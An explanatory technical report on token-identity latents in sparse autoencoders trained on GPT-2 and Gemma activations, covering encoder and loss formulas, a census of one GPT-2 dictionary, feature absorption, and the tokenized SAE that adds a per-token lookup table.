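# Token-identity latents in sparse autoencoders and the designs that add a per-token lookup table

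## Sparse autoencoders and the current token

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites each of a larger network's internal activations as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies what computations happen inside neural networks, use it mostly on language models. Individual neurons are poor units of analysis because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to recover those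 combinations.

Each entry in the learned list is a latent, and the full list is the dictionary. Researchers hope that each latent stands for one concept, but some respond to little more than the identity of the current token, which is a word or word fragment. Several research groups have redesigned the sparse autoencoder to have fewer of these latents. Their argument depends on how a language model stores the current token and on the dictionary's limited size.

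### How a token enters the model

GPT-2 and most later language models are transformers. Before a transformer processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or line breaks. In the model that Bricken and colleagues studied, "Pattern" becomes " P" followed by "attern". The tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, which has about 50,000 items in GPT-2 and 256,000 in Google's Gemma 2B. An embedding table then supplies one vector for each token. In GPT-2 small, the model used in much of the work on token latents, that vector has 768 numbers.

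From here on, each position in the text has its own running vector, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel between layers. Every layer computes something from the stream and adds its result back in, so that the vector at position $i$ on arrival at layer $\ell$ is a plain sum:

$$x_i^{(\ell)} = e(t_i) + \sum_{m<\ell} o_i^{(m)}$$

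Here $t_i$ is the token at that position, $e(t_i)$ is its embedding, and $o_i^{(m)}$ is what layer $m$ added. (GPT-2 also adds a vector that encodes the position itself.)

The current token's embedding is in the residual stream before any layer runs, when the stream holds nothing about the rest of the text. Only attention layers move information between positions, so information about earlier words is added later. Elhage and colleagues point out that information persists in the stream unless a layer deletes it by writing out its negative, and they saw hints that some neurons and attention heads do this. Whether the embedding is still easy to make out halfway up the network therefore has to be measured.

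A token's identity helps a model predict the next token. Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, in which the embedding passes straight to the output that predicts the next token. Such a model can at best learn which tokens tend to follow which, for example "Obama" after "Barack". Every larger transformer contains the same direct path, and its layers add to that path's output. A latent that fires on a particular token therefore picks up information the model uses.

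### Encoder, decoder and loss

Take the residual stream at one layer and one position, a vector $x$ of length $d$. A sparse autoencoder approximates it as a fixed vector plus a weighted sum of directions:

$$x \approx b_{dec} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The $d_i$ are the decoder vectors, one for each of the $n$ latents, and $f_i(x)$ is the activation of latent $i$, which is zero for nearly all latents on any given input. A real case makes this less abstract. In the forum post *Tentatively found 600 monosemantic features in a small LM*, the input is "Let u be f(8). Let w", and the activation at the final "w" comes out as 4 times a latent for the letter "w" plus 7 times a latent for "Let" followed by a variable name. (The vector there holds neuron activations and not the residual stream, but the arithmetic is the same.)

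Two short formulas produce the weights and the reconstruction. In the form that Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, start from, they are:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\, f(x) + b_{dec}$$

The first line is the encoder. It subtracts the bias $b_{dec}$, a vector of length $d$ that represents something like a typical activation, from the input activation. It then takes the dot product of the result with each of the $n$ rows of $W_{enc}$, which gives one raw score per latent. Each latent's entry in $b_{enc}$ shifts its score up or down, and a negative entry acts as a threshold. ReLU then replaces every negative score with zero. The second line is the decoder. The columns of $W_{dec}$ are the decoder vectors, so multiplying by it sums the active latents' vectors, each weighted by the latent's activation. Adding $b_{dec}$ back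 gives the reconstruction $\hat{x}$.

Training adjusts all of these numbers by gradient descent on activations that the language model produces while it runs over ordinary text. The standard loss, which Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, write out term by term, is:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1$$

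The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the sum of the latent activations multiplied by a constant $\lambda$, which the researcher picks; a larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active latents. Without this penalty, the autoencoder could copy its input through and learn meaningless latents, because a dictionary has many more latents than the activation has dimensions.

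Researchers want to limit the number of active latents, but that count is not differentiable, so they penalize the sum of activations instead. An autoencoder could halve this penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving all its activations and doubling the length of its decoder vectors. To prevent this, decoder vectors are kept at length one, a rule common since Bricken and colleagues. The penalty also causes shrinkage, which means that every active latent fires a little too weakly. Suppose a single latent with activation $f$ and a unit decoder vector has to account for a component of size $a$. The loss is $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$, and its minimum is at $f = a - \lambda/2$, so with $a = 5$ and $\lambda = 1$ the activation is 4.5.

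Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoid both problems with TopK, a different activation rule:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec})\big)$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the others to zero. This removes the penalty from the loss, leaving $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$, and lets the researcher set the number of active latents directly instead of searching for a $\lambda$ that produces it. A later variant, BatchTopK, applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so one token may use more than $k$ latents and another fewer, as long as the average is $k$.

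### Size, sparsity and error

A sparse autoencoder's expansion factor is the number of latents divided by the length of the activation vector. In *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (2024), Joseph Bloom released a set of autoencoders, called RES-JB in later work, with an expansion factor of 32. GPT-2 small's activation vectors have 768 dimensions, so the set has 24,576 latents per layer. Dooms and Wilhelm trained theirs on the same model with an expansion factor of 16, which gives 12,288 latents.

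L0 is the average number of latents active per token. Bloom gives 65.47 for the RES-JB dictionary at layer 8, so about one latent in 375 fires on a typical token. With TopK, L0 is $k$. A lower L0 gives a shorter, more readable description of each activation but, other things equal, a worse reconstruction.

Two measures of how much worse recur in the work on token latents. Normalized error, or NMSE, compares the size of the miss with the size of the activation:

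$$\mathrm{NMSE}(x) = \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2}{\lVert x \rVert_2}$$

For a toy activation $x = (3, 4)$ and a reconstruction $\hat{x} = (3, 3)$, the error vector $(0, 1)$ has length 1 and the activation has length 5, so the normalized error is 0.2. Dooms and Wilhelm's formula does not square the norms, despite the "mean squared error" in the abbreviation. Squaring them would give 0.04. Gao and colleagues square the error and divide it by the error from always predicting the average activation. Normalized errors from different papers are therefore often not comparable.

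The other measure asks how far the language model's predictions suffer. One runs the model on some text, swaps the activation at the chosen layer for its reconstruction, lets the remaining layers carry on from there, and records the cross-entropy: the average, over the text, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. Added cross-entropy is the relative rise over the undisturbed model:

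$$\mathrm{CE}_{added}(x) = \frac{\mathrm{CE}_{patched}(x) - \mathrm{CE}_{clean}(x)}{\mathrm{CE}_{clean}(x)}$$

For example, Bloom reports that GPT-2 small has a loss of about 3.3 on its own and 3.45 with the layer 8 reconstruction in place, an increase of $0.15 / 3.3$, or roughly 4.5%. The geometric mean probability that the model gives the correct next token drops from about 3.7% to 3.2%. Bloom gives the loss without the reconstruction to only one decimal place, so the true percentage increase in loss could be anywhere from 3% to 6%.

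Many papers instead report "loss recovered", which compares the increase in loss from using the reconstruction with the increase from replacing the activation with zeros. Gao and colleagues object that zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much that nearly any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Their largest autoencoder, which has 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4 activations, scores 98.2%, but using its reconstructions raises GPT-4's loss to that of a model trained with a tenth as much compute.

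The two measures can give different results because normalized error counts every part of the activation by its size, whether or not later layers use it. Neither measures whether the latents are meaningful. Gao and colleagues describe the limiting case of an infinitely wide dictionary with $k = 1$, which could reconstruct every activation perfectly by keeping a separate latent for each point in the space but would explain nothing.

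### "Recipe" and health hazards

Dooms and Wilhelm inspected a run of latents in the RES-JB dictionary for layer 8 by hand. They describe the latent at index 7 only as firing on "recipe" and "recipes". This is a token latent, one that fires mainly because of the current token's identity, whatever the context. One can test for this by holding the token fixed and changing the text before it. If the latent fires about as strongly in "my grandmother's recipe" as in "a recipe for disaster", the earlier words have little effect on it. The "recipe" latent is also a single-token latent, since one vocabulary item and its spelling variants account for it. Other token latents can cover a set of tokens, such as numbers in general.

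A contextual latent depends on earlier text as well as the current token. Dooms and Wilhelm show one that they label "health hazard", from a sparse autoencoder they trained with an added lookup table that stores one vector per token. It fires on snippets about people out of work through injury, exposure to fumes and airborne particles, people susceptible to seizures, and slight protection from rust. It also fires on snippets about asteroid showers and marital property at risk of foreclosure, so "harm that somebody would like to prevent" may be a better label. The snippets have no single token or spelling in common. Dooms and Wilhelm chose this latent as a showcase, so it isn't evidence of what is typical. The snippets also can't prove that the latent depends on context, since "injury" might activate it in any sentence. Still, a list of tokens would describe this latent poorly, whereas it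 fully describes the "recipe" latent.

Many latents fall in between. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) describes a latent that fires on some apostrophes and on no other token, while other latents respond to the apostrophe in "they'll" or in "don't". Bricken and colleagues call these token-in-context latents, and one of their larger dictionaries has more than a hundred that respond primarily to "the", each in a different kind of text. By the definition above, all of these count as contextual. So does the "Let" latent from the algebra example, although it needs only one earlier token.

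### Two kinds of scarcity

A dictionary can run short of latents, because the researcher fixes their number $n$ before training. The 24,576 latents of a RES-JB dictionary would not cover half of GPT-2's vocabulary at one latent per token, even if they represented nothing else. The usable number may be smaller, because some latents stop firing early in training and never recover. Bloom calls these dead latents permanently lost capacity. At the first layer, only 80% of the RES-JB latents are alive, and Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die in runs without countermeasures.

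A dictionary can also use only a limited number of latents at each position. If $k$ is 30 and three latents represent the current token, "recipe", only 27 are left for everything else in the activation, such as the topic, the grammar, who is speaking and what probably comes next. The ReLU version has no hard cap, but each active latent adds to the penalty, which has much the same effect. The limit matters especially for token identity because every position has a current token, whereas a latent for health hazards is needed only in the small share of text where they come up.

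The two limits conflict. A dedicated latent for "recipe" uses only one of the 30 active latents when the word appears, but it takes up a slot in the dictionary and does nothing on other tokens. The autoencoder could save that slot by representing "recipe" with several broader latents, perhaps one for food words and one for singular nouns, but it would then use more of the 30 each time the word appears. Leaving out the token's identity is hardly an option, because the embedding is part of what the autoencoder has to reconstruct and any omission raises the error.

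It is less clear whether token latents cause a shortage of latents or result from one. Bricken and colleagues lean towards thinking they result from it. Their smallest dictionaries contained latents that fired on every instance of one token, such as " P" at the start of a word, which puzzled them because a model has no obvious reason to spend capacity on that. They suggest that the model has many concepts for " P" in different contexts, and that a dictionary with too few latents cannot tell them apart and merges them. If so, making the dictionary larger should be enough to break up the token latents. Dooms and Wilhelm think token latents cause the shortage. In their view, common tokens appear so often in the training text that reconstructing them well dominates the loss, and this takes up latents that the dictionary could use for something more interesting. If they are right, handling token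 identity outside the dictionary should leave more latents, and more of the active slots at each position, for contextual concepts. But the freed capacity might instead go to another shallow pattern, such as common word pairs, and the equations don't rule that out.

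## A census of one GPT-2 dictionary

Dooms and Wilhelm had spent a good deal of time browsing sparse autoencoder latents on Neuronpedia, a public website, and the vast majority of those they saw seemed to respond to tokens and not to context. To measure this, they examined the RES-JB dictionary for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, which contains the "recipe" latent. Layer 8 is deep enough in the twelve-layer model that one would expect some complex behavior. According to Bloom's release post, *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, 100% of the dictionary's latents are alive, so dead latents don't distort the count.

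### Fifty thousand two-token prompts

Dooms and Wilhelm ran the model separately on each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, in a prompt containing only BOS, the special token that marks the beginning of a sequence, and the token itself. A single token is called a unigram, so the activation at the second position is the token's unigram activation. It holds what the model has computed about the token by layer 8 without any other text as context. Passing it through the encoder gives the latents that respond to the token alone.

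BOS is included because any token in the first position would have an unusually large residual stream. Gao and colleagues found that the norm of GPT-2 small's residual stream is more than ten times larger at the first position than at other positions, except in the earliest layers and the last.

Of the layer 8 latents, 76% fired on at least one bare token and 24% fired on none. Dooms and Wilhelm then checked whether these responses predict the tokens on which a latent fires in longer prompts. Within the 76%, the bare token with the strongest response was a match for 39% of latents, and at least one bare token was a match for 66%. They don't spell out the matching rule any further. The last two figures are shares of a share, so they shrink when one takes them over the whole dictionary:

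| Result for a layer 8 latent | Share as reported | Share of all latents | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires on some bare token | 76% | 76% | 18,700 |
| Strongest bare token matches | 39% of the 76% | 30% | 7,300 |
| At least one bare token matches | 66% of the 76% | 50% | 12,300 |
| Fires on no bare token | 24% | 24% | 5,900 |

Dooms and Wilhelm's main estimate is that 35% to 45% of the latents reconstruct common unigrams. This range falls between the 30% and 50% in the table, so it is a sensible guess, but they don't derive it from the counts.

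The counts could be too high or too low. A match shows which token a latent fires on, but not that the latent fires on that token everywhere, as a token latent would. A latent for "the" in mathematical prose may well respond to a bare "the" and so count as a match. The probe also puts every token directly after BOS, and some latents' activations depend on position. In their own GPT-2 dictionaries for layer 8, Gao and colleagues repeatedly found a latent, active on about 35% of tokens, that fires more the earlier a token comes. Such a latent could respond to thousands of bare tokens because of their position. Dooms and Wilhelm acknowledge in a footnote that a latent that responds to no unigrams, or to too many, may simply have a strong positional bias. They also advise ignoring weak activations, which probably mean that a latent has detected nothing, but they state no threshold for the 76%.

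No published count supports their other estimate, that almost 70% of latents reconstruct common bigrams. This group must overlap with the 35% in the first estimate, since the two add up to more than 100%. The overlap is probably large, because a latent that fires on any "recipe" will also fire on "the recipe". So the 70% means that most latents fire on some common pair of tokens, not that they need two tokens to fire.

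The sources also define the remaining 24% differently. The paper describes them as latents that no unigram activates, while Dooms and Wilhelm's longer forum post describes them as latents that no short n-gram activates. The second group should be smaller, if anything. The paper also mentions a larger test with the 212,000 most common n-grams of up to six tokens. These did not activate a minority of latents, which Dooms and Wilhelm thought had more interesting meanings.

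### Twenty-one latents by hand

Dooms and Wilhelm also read through the first 21 latents of the dictionary and gave each a label and a type. The index order has no known meaning, so this is about as good as a random sample of 21. Their types sort as follows:

| What the latent responds to | Their labels | Count |
|---|---|---|
| One token | "Pier", "in", "recipe", two forms of the letter L, "told", "example", "With", "Ste" | 9 |
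| Any of several tokens | numbers; weeks, months and years; "solved", "addressed" and "resolved"; "Anglo", "Alred" and "Pf" | 4 |
| Certain pairs of tokens | the token after "sorry"; numerals in brackets; the "s" in "20s" | 3 |
| Tokens or pairs, plus earlier text | adjectives for fame; phrases of cause such as "due to" | 2 |
| Earlier text | a separator or time latent; one they were unsure of | 2 |
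| No type given | "Really not sure" | 1 |

Thirteen of the 21 latents (62%) are token latents in the sense of this report, and nine of those respond to a single token each. The three pair latents are barely contextual, since each depends on only one earlier token. Dooms and Wilhelm describe more than half of the 21 as uninteresting reconstructions, which holds whether or not the pair latents are counted among them.

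The 62% is well above their estimate of 35% to 45%, but the gap may be chance, because the 95% confidence interval around 13 out of 21 latents runs from roughly 41% to 79%. Hand labels also tend to make latents look cleaner than they are. People usually label a latent by looking at the snippets on which it fires most strongly, and Bloom's post warns that such snippets can be very misleading. A latent whose strongest examples all contain "told" can fire weakly on many other things. By both methods, token latents make up a large part of this dictionary, somewhere between a third and two thirds, and neither method justifies a more precise figure.

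### How much of an activation is its last token?

Dooms and Wilhelm explain the census in two steps, starting with the language model. They claim that the activation at any position depends mostly on the last few tokens, even deep in the network and in long texts.

They measured this with cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

$$\cos(x, u) = \frac{x \cdot u}{\lVert x \rVert_2 \, \lVert u \rVert_2}$$

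Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Approximating $x$ by the best multiple of $u$ leaves a fraction $1 - \cos^2(x,u)$ of $x$'s squared length unexplained. At a similarity of 0.8, a scaled copy of $u$ alone accounts for 64% of the squared length.

Dooms and Wilhelm took the activation at the last position of about 38,000 prompts of 128 tokens and compared each with the unigram activations of the whole vocabulary. At each layer, they recorded that activation's similarity to the closest unigram activation, to that of the prompt's last token, and, as a control, to that of the prompt's first token. The closest unigram activation was very similar to the real activation in every model and at every layer, and the last token's was often nearly as similar. In GPT-2 small, they also cut prompts down to their last two or three tokens, and three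 were generally enough to approximate the real activation well throughout the network.

If all the raw activations at a layer share a large common part, any two of them will look alike, which is why the first-token control matters. A second test avoids most of this problem by finding the unigram activation nearest to the prompt's activation. The common part raises every candidate's similarity about equally, so it doesn't favor the right one. Dooms and Wilhelm counted how often the nearest unigram was the prompt's last token or a variant that differs only in capitals or surrounding spaces. This happened more than 20% of the time at every layer of every model they tried, including Gemma 2B, where a random guess among 256,000 tokens would almost never be right.

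The 20% is a lower bound, and the figures for GPT-2 small are higher. In a comment under the forum post, Wilhelm and Dooms put the rate of exact matches at 77% for layer 5 and 35% for layer 10, so the last token becomes harder to identify in later layers but doesn't disappear. A close approximation of the activation also isn't a close approximation of the model's behavior. Dooms and Wilhelm say that running the model on n-gram activations would not give a similar prediction loss. The part of the activation that context adds may have a small norm and still account for most of the model's predictive performance.

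Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, found something that looks like the opposite. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the current token or a nearby one from the activation at a given layer of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. Some words span several tokens that mean nothing useful individually. For example, Llama-2's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". On the last token of such words, and of multi-token names like "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy fell sharply within the early layers, both for the current token and for the ones before it. Accuracy did not collapse this way on other tokens.

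Feucht and colleagues think the model replaces the pieces with a representation of the whole word. They doubt that the probes had merely seen too few names in training, because accuracy should then also have collapsed on the first and middle tokens of a name, and it didn't.

This narrows Dooms and Wilhelm's claim more than it contradicts it. On a sample of ordinary text, Feucht and colleagues' probes lost the current token gradually over the layers, much like the decline from 77% to 35% in GPT-2. The sharp loss occurs only where the token is a poor unit of meaning, and there a dictionary would probably hold latents for whole words or names instead. Dooms and Wilhelm see such a shift, with unigrams activating more latents in early layers and bigrams in later ones, and they note that many common words need several tokens. The two studies also used different models and tests. A probe measures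 whether a classifier can extract the token, while the nearest-unigram test measures whether the token dominates the vector's direction.

### A million to one

The second step in the explanation is that common tokens supply most of the training data, because a sparse autoencoder is trained on one activation per token of text. Dooms and Wilhelm counted n-grams in OpenWebText, the collection of web pages on which Bloom trained RES-JB, and found about 2,000 that occur more than a million times as often as an arbitrary n-gram. They compare the effect to a classifier that learns to favor one class because it was trained on far more examples of it than of the others. Squared-error training is likewise known to underestimate rare cases.

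If this is right, RES-JB should do better on common tokens, and it does. At layers 5, 8 and 11, more frequent unigrams have lower reconstruction error and activate fewer latents. The trend is weaker for bigrams, although some very common ones, such as "of the" and "in the", also have low error. Dooms and Wilhelm think this is because the most common bigrams consist of common unigrams that the dictionary already reconstructs well. In their picture, the most frequent tokens get a latent each, and rarer tokens share one with tokens of similar meaning, as "solved", "addressed" and "resolved" do.

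The reason frequency matters is easy to work out. Suppose that a component of size $a$ is present in a fraction $p$ of tokens and that no latent yet accounts for it. Each time it appears, it adds $a^2$ to the squared error. A new latent with a unit decoder vector in the right direction removes nearly all of that, so its average benefit per training token is

$$\text{saving} = p \cdot a^2$$

Gao and colleagues use almost the same quantity, the average squared activation of a latent, as an approximation of how much it reduces the error, and they call it the latent's importance. With an L1 penalty the saving is slightly lower, $p\,(a - \lambda/2)^2$, because of shrinkage. Here are four possible latents, with invented but not absurd numbers:

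| Candidate latent | Fires on | Size $a$ | Saving $p \cdot a^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common token ("in") | 1 token in 50 | 20 | 8 |
| Broad topic (legal text) | 1 in 200 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Rare concept (health hazards) | 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 0.01 |
| Rare token ("recipe") | 1 in 50,000 | 20 | 0.008 |

A latent for "in" reduces the loss 800 times as much as one for health hazards, with a factor of 200 coming from frequency and a factor of 4 from size. Gradient descent will therefore learn the "in" latent long before the other, and it will reduce precision on health hazards considerably if that makes the fit to "in" exact.

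The last row doesn't fit the argument well, though. The "recipe" latent is worth slightly less than the one for health hazards, and the topic latent, which fires on many runs of tokens in a legal document, is worth far more than either. Imbalance favors any frequent feature, and many contextual features are frequent. It explains "in", "With" and "told" in the hand-labelled list well, but it explains "Pier" and "Ste" much less well unless the token's component is large enough to make up for its rarity, in which case the explanation is the component's size.

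### What a bigger dictionary does with its extra latents

If a dictionary has room only for the most valuable latents, a larger one should add the next most valuable. Dooms and Wilhelm tested this on a series of layer 8 dictionaries of different sizes that Bloom also trained. For each latent, they counted how many bare tokens produced an activation above 5. In the small dictionaries, few latents responded to only one token or a handful, since there was no room for that much detail. At medium size, many latents responded to several tokens each. In the largest, more latents responded to one specific token.

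Gao and colleagues came across a related pattern while looking for something else. They wanted to know whether latents fall into groups that use separate parts of the activation space, and they found two groups with a fuzzy border. About 25% of latents mostly used one quarter of the dimensions, and these seemed to fire on a narrow range of tokens. To measure this, they took each latent's average squared activation on every vocabulary token, scaled the values to sum to one, and computed

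$$m_i = \exp\Big(-\sum_v \tilde{A}_{i,v} \log \tilde{A}_{i,v}\Big)$$

where $\tilde{A}_{i,v}$ is the share of latent $i$'s squared activation that falls on token $v$. The result works as an effective number of tokens. A latent that fires equally on five tokens scores 5, and one with 90% of its activation on one token and 10% on another scores about 1.4. Every latent in the smaller group scored below 100, while some in the larger group reached 1,000.

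Dooms and Wilhelm cite this as support, and it does favor their view, but a latent that fires on 80 different tokens is much less specific than a "recipe" latent. The 25% also isn't a count of token latents, because the larger group includes other narrow latents. For example, a latent for chess notation would also have a low score, but it could still depend on context.

Bricken and colleagues expected growth to have the opposite effect, and their general " P" latents did split by context in larger dictionaries, a process they called feature splitting. Latents for concepts also split. For example, one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, became three when the dictionary grew from 512 to 4,096 latents, and many more at 16,384.

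The two findings are more compatible than they seem. A latent for "the" in mathematical prose may respond to a bare "the" and to no other bare token, and Dooms and Wilhelm's method would then count it the same way as a latent for every "the". Their curve shows that latents concentrate on single tokens as the dictionary grows, but not whether they also become more selective about context. A dictionary too small to cover the vocabulary token by token also has little room to split "recipe" by context. In either case, a larger dictionary yields narrower latents that are still tied to particular tokens.

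Splitting produces more latents, each still easy to read. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a worse form of it. The paper reports that Gemma Scope, a large public set of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma models, has latents for the first letter of a word. At layer 3, latent 6510 of one dictionary fires on tokens that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines false alarms and misses, and its maximum is 1). But it does not fire on "short". Another latent, 1085, fires on "short" and its spelling variants instead.

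The "short" latent, number 1085, carries the missing information. Its decoder vector points slightly in the "starts with S" direction, with about a fifth of the main latent's cosine similarity, but it fires about five times as strongly on "short", so it contributes about the same amount in that direction. Chanin and colleagues then had the model name the first letter of words while they removed latents one at a time. Removing latent 1085 hurt the answer for "short" far more than removing any other latent. When they first took the "starts with S" component out of latent 1085, removing the latent no longer made a significant difference. They use the term absorption for this pattern, in which a token latent represents a general feature in place of the main latent.

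The cause is one concept's dependence on another, not frequency. Chanin and colleagues trained a tiny autoencoder on artificial data with four concepts, each with its own direction. When the concepts appeared independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. They then changed the data so that one concept appeared only when another did, as "short" appears only where "starts with S" does. The latent for the first concept then combined both directions, and the latent for the second stopped firing when the first concept was present.

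The sparsity penalty is enough to produce absorption. Say the two directions are at right angles and each has size 1. With a separate latent for each, "short" activates both at strength 1, and the penalty is $2\lambda$. One latent whose unit decoder vector points halfway between the two gives the same perfect reconstruction at strength $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. Merging lowers the penalty each time the word occurs, however rare the word is, and under TopK it frees one of the $k$ slots. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, hundreds in all, and varying the dictionary size or sparsity didn't eliminate it.

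Dooms and Wilhelm don't discuss this reason for a dictionary to have token latents. Almost any token implies other facts, such as its first letter, its part of speech and whether it has a capital. A latent for "recipe" can represent all of them with a single activation. Calling such latents "uninteresting" is therefore slightly risky, since a researcher who sets them aside may also be setting aside part of the model's information about the letter S.

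### Frequency or content?

Dooms and Wilhelm give both reasons for the census results, that every activation contains its token and that token frequencies are imbalanced in training. They usually mention the two reasons together, but each would need a different remedy. If frequency is the problem, one could resample the training text so that rare material counts for more. Resampling will mostly change which tokens get a latent if the problem is that every activation contains its token.

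Imbalance in the n-gram counts would hardly matter if activations of the same token weren't similar to one another. Bare-token activations in the strict sense, where a single token comes right after BOS, are scarce in training. Neuronpedia's *0-RES-JB*, the page for the set's layer 0 dictionary, lists a context size of 128 tokens, so if each sequence opens with BOS, fewer than 1% of the training activations are of this type. The autoencoder trains far more on tokens like "the" in thousands of different sentences, and those activations count as repetitions only because the token's own contribution makes them similar.

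Bloom trained all twelve RES-JB dictionaries on the same corpus, so the imbalance is the same at every depth and can't explain differences between layers. Those differences are large. Bare tokens activate more latents in early layers, and bigrams activate more in later ones. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* counts single-token latents more strictly and finds them concentrated in layer 0. That layer's dictionary only has to reconstruct the token's embedding and position, yet about 12 latents fire on a typical token, compared with about 65 at layer 8. Bloom used the same penalty coefficient for every layer while activations grow with depth, so the penalty is effectively weaker in later layers. This makes the comparison imperfect, but a weaker penalty wouldn't obviously turn token latents into bigram latents.

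Every activation contains its token, whether "the" or "Pier", but RES-JB reconstructs the activations of common tokens better and with fewer latents. Frequency explains this difference, which content can't. The sum predicts the same pattern, with $a$ set by the content of the activation and $p$ by the text. This evidence is still only correlational. Rare tokens differ from common ones in other ways (many are odd fragments), and Dooms and Wilhelm measured the error on bare tokens, not on tokens in running text. A direct test would train a second dictionary on activations resampled so that every token appears equally often. If most of the token latents disappeared, imbalance would be the main cause. The evidence from the layers and from absorption suggests that they would remain, but spread over rarer tokens.

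On this reading, the better remedy is to supply the token's contribution from outside the dictionary, as a lookup table does, because that acts on $a$ directly and leaves the text unchanged.

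## The tokenized sparse autoencoder and how it is trained

A tokenized SAE is an ordinary sparse autoencoder with a lookup table that holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. At each position, the decoder adds the current token's vector to the reconstruction. Dooms and Wilhelm presented the design at a 2024 workshop on mechanistic interpretability. They also call the vectors per-token biases, because each is added to the reconstruction like $b_{dec}$, but only for one token.

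### One extra term

Let $x_t$ be the activation at a position whose current token is $t$. The two formulas of the sparse autoencoder become:

$$f(x_t) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{enc}(x_t - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}\big)$$

$$\hat{x}_t = W_{dec}\, f(x_t) + b_{dec} + W_{lookup}(t)$$

$W_{lookup}$ is a matrix with one row per vocabulary item, and $W_{lookup}(t)$ is the row for token $t$. For GPT-2 small, the matrix has 50,257 rows of 768 numbers. The encoder, in the first line, is unchanged. The table is needed only to reconstruct the activation, so a researcher who just wants to know which latents fire on a text can ignore it. The same lookup term works with TopK or any other activation function, since those change only the first line.

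A lookup-table row is simpler than a latent because it has no encoder. The decoder adds it at full strength if and only if its token is the current one, so its activation condition is known in advance. Rows don't count toward the L1 penalty or the $k$ slots, which depend only on $f(x)$, but they do add parameters, and a fair comparison with an ordinary dictionary has to account for them.

### What a row learns

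Suppose first that there is no dictionary, only $b_{dec}$ and the table. Write $w_t$ for the row of token $t$ and $p_t$ for the share of training positions where $t$ is the current token. The average squared error is then

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t p_t\, \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert x - b_{dec} - w_t \rVert_2^2 \,\big|\, t\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}[\cdot \mid t]$ is the average over positions with token $t$. The gradient for one row is

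$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_t} = -2\,p_t\,\big(\mathbb{E}[x \mid t] - b_{dec} - w_t\big)$$

It is zero when $b_{dec} + w_t = \mathbb{E}[x \mid t]$, that is, when the bias and the row sum to the token's mean activation, which I'll write as $\mu_t$.

The frequency $p_t$ affects the size of the gradient but not the solution. Given enough training, the row for a rare token such as "Pier" fits that token's average as well as the row for "in" fits the average for "in". In an ordinary dictionary, by contrast, common tokens each get their own latent and rarer ones share latents.

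Let $\mu$ be the mean of all activations. The squared error with only $b_{dec}$ splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert x - \mu \rVert_2^2 = \sum_t p_t \lVert \mu_t - \mu \rVert_2^2 + \sum_t p_t\, \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert x - \mu_t \rVert_2^2 \,\big|\, t\big]$$

The first sum is the variance between tokens, or how far the tokens' averages lie from the overall average, and the table removes it. The second sum is the variance within tokens, or how much one token's activations differ across contexts. The table leaves this part to the dictionary.

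Here are four invented activations with two numbers each, all equally common:

| Text | Activation |
|---|---|
| "recipe" in a cookbook | (6, 3) |
| "recipe" in "a recipe for disaster" | (6, −1) |
| "judge" in a court report | (0, 3) |
| "judge" in "don't judge a book by its cover" | (0, −1) |

The first number in each activation depends on the token, and the second on whether the word is meant literally. The overall mean is (3, 1), and each activation is at squared distance $3^2 + 2^2 = 13$ from it. The token means, (6, 1) and (0, 1), are each at squared distance 9 from the overall mean, so the table removes 9 of the 13 before any latent fires.

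Suppose only one latent can be active for the cookbook activation, (6, 3). An ordinary sparse autoencoder subtracts $b_{dec} = (3, 1)$, which leaves (3, 2). If it has a "recipe" latent with decoder vector (1, 0) and a latent for literal uses with decoder vector (0, 1), their scores are 3 and 2. TopK keeps the "recipe" latent, so the reconstruction is $(3, 1) + 3 \cdot (1, 0) = (6, 1)$, with a normalized error of $2/\sqrt{45}$, or about 0.30. With a table, the row for "recipe" is (3, 0), so the bias and the row already add up to (6, 1). The one active latent can then be the one for literal uses, which makes the reconstruction exact.

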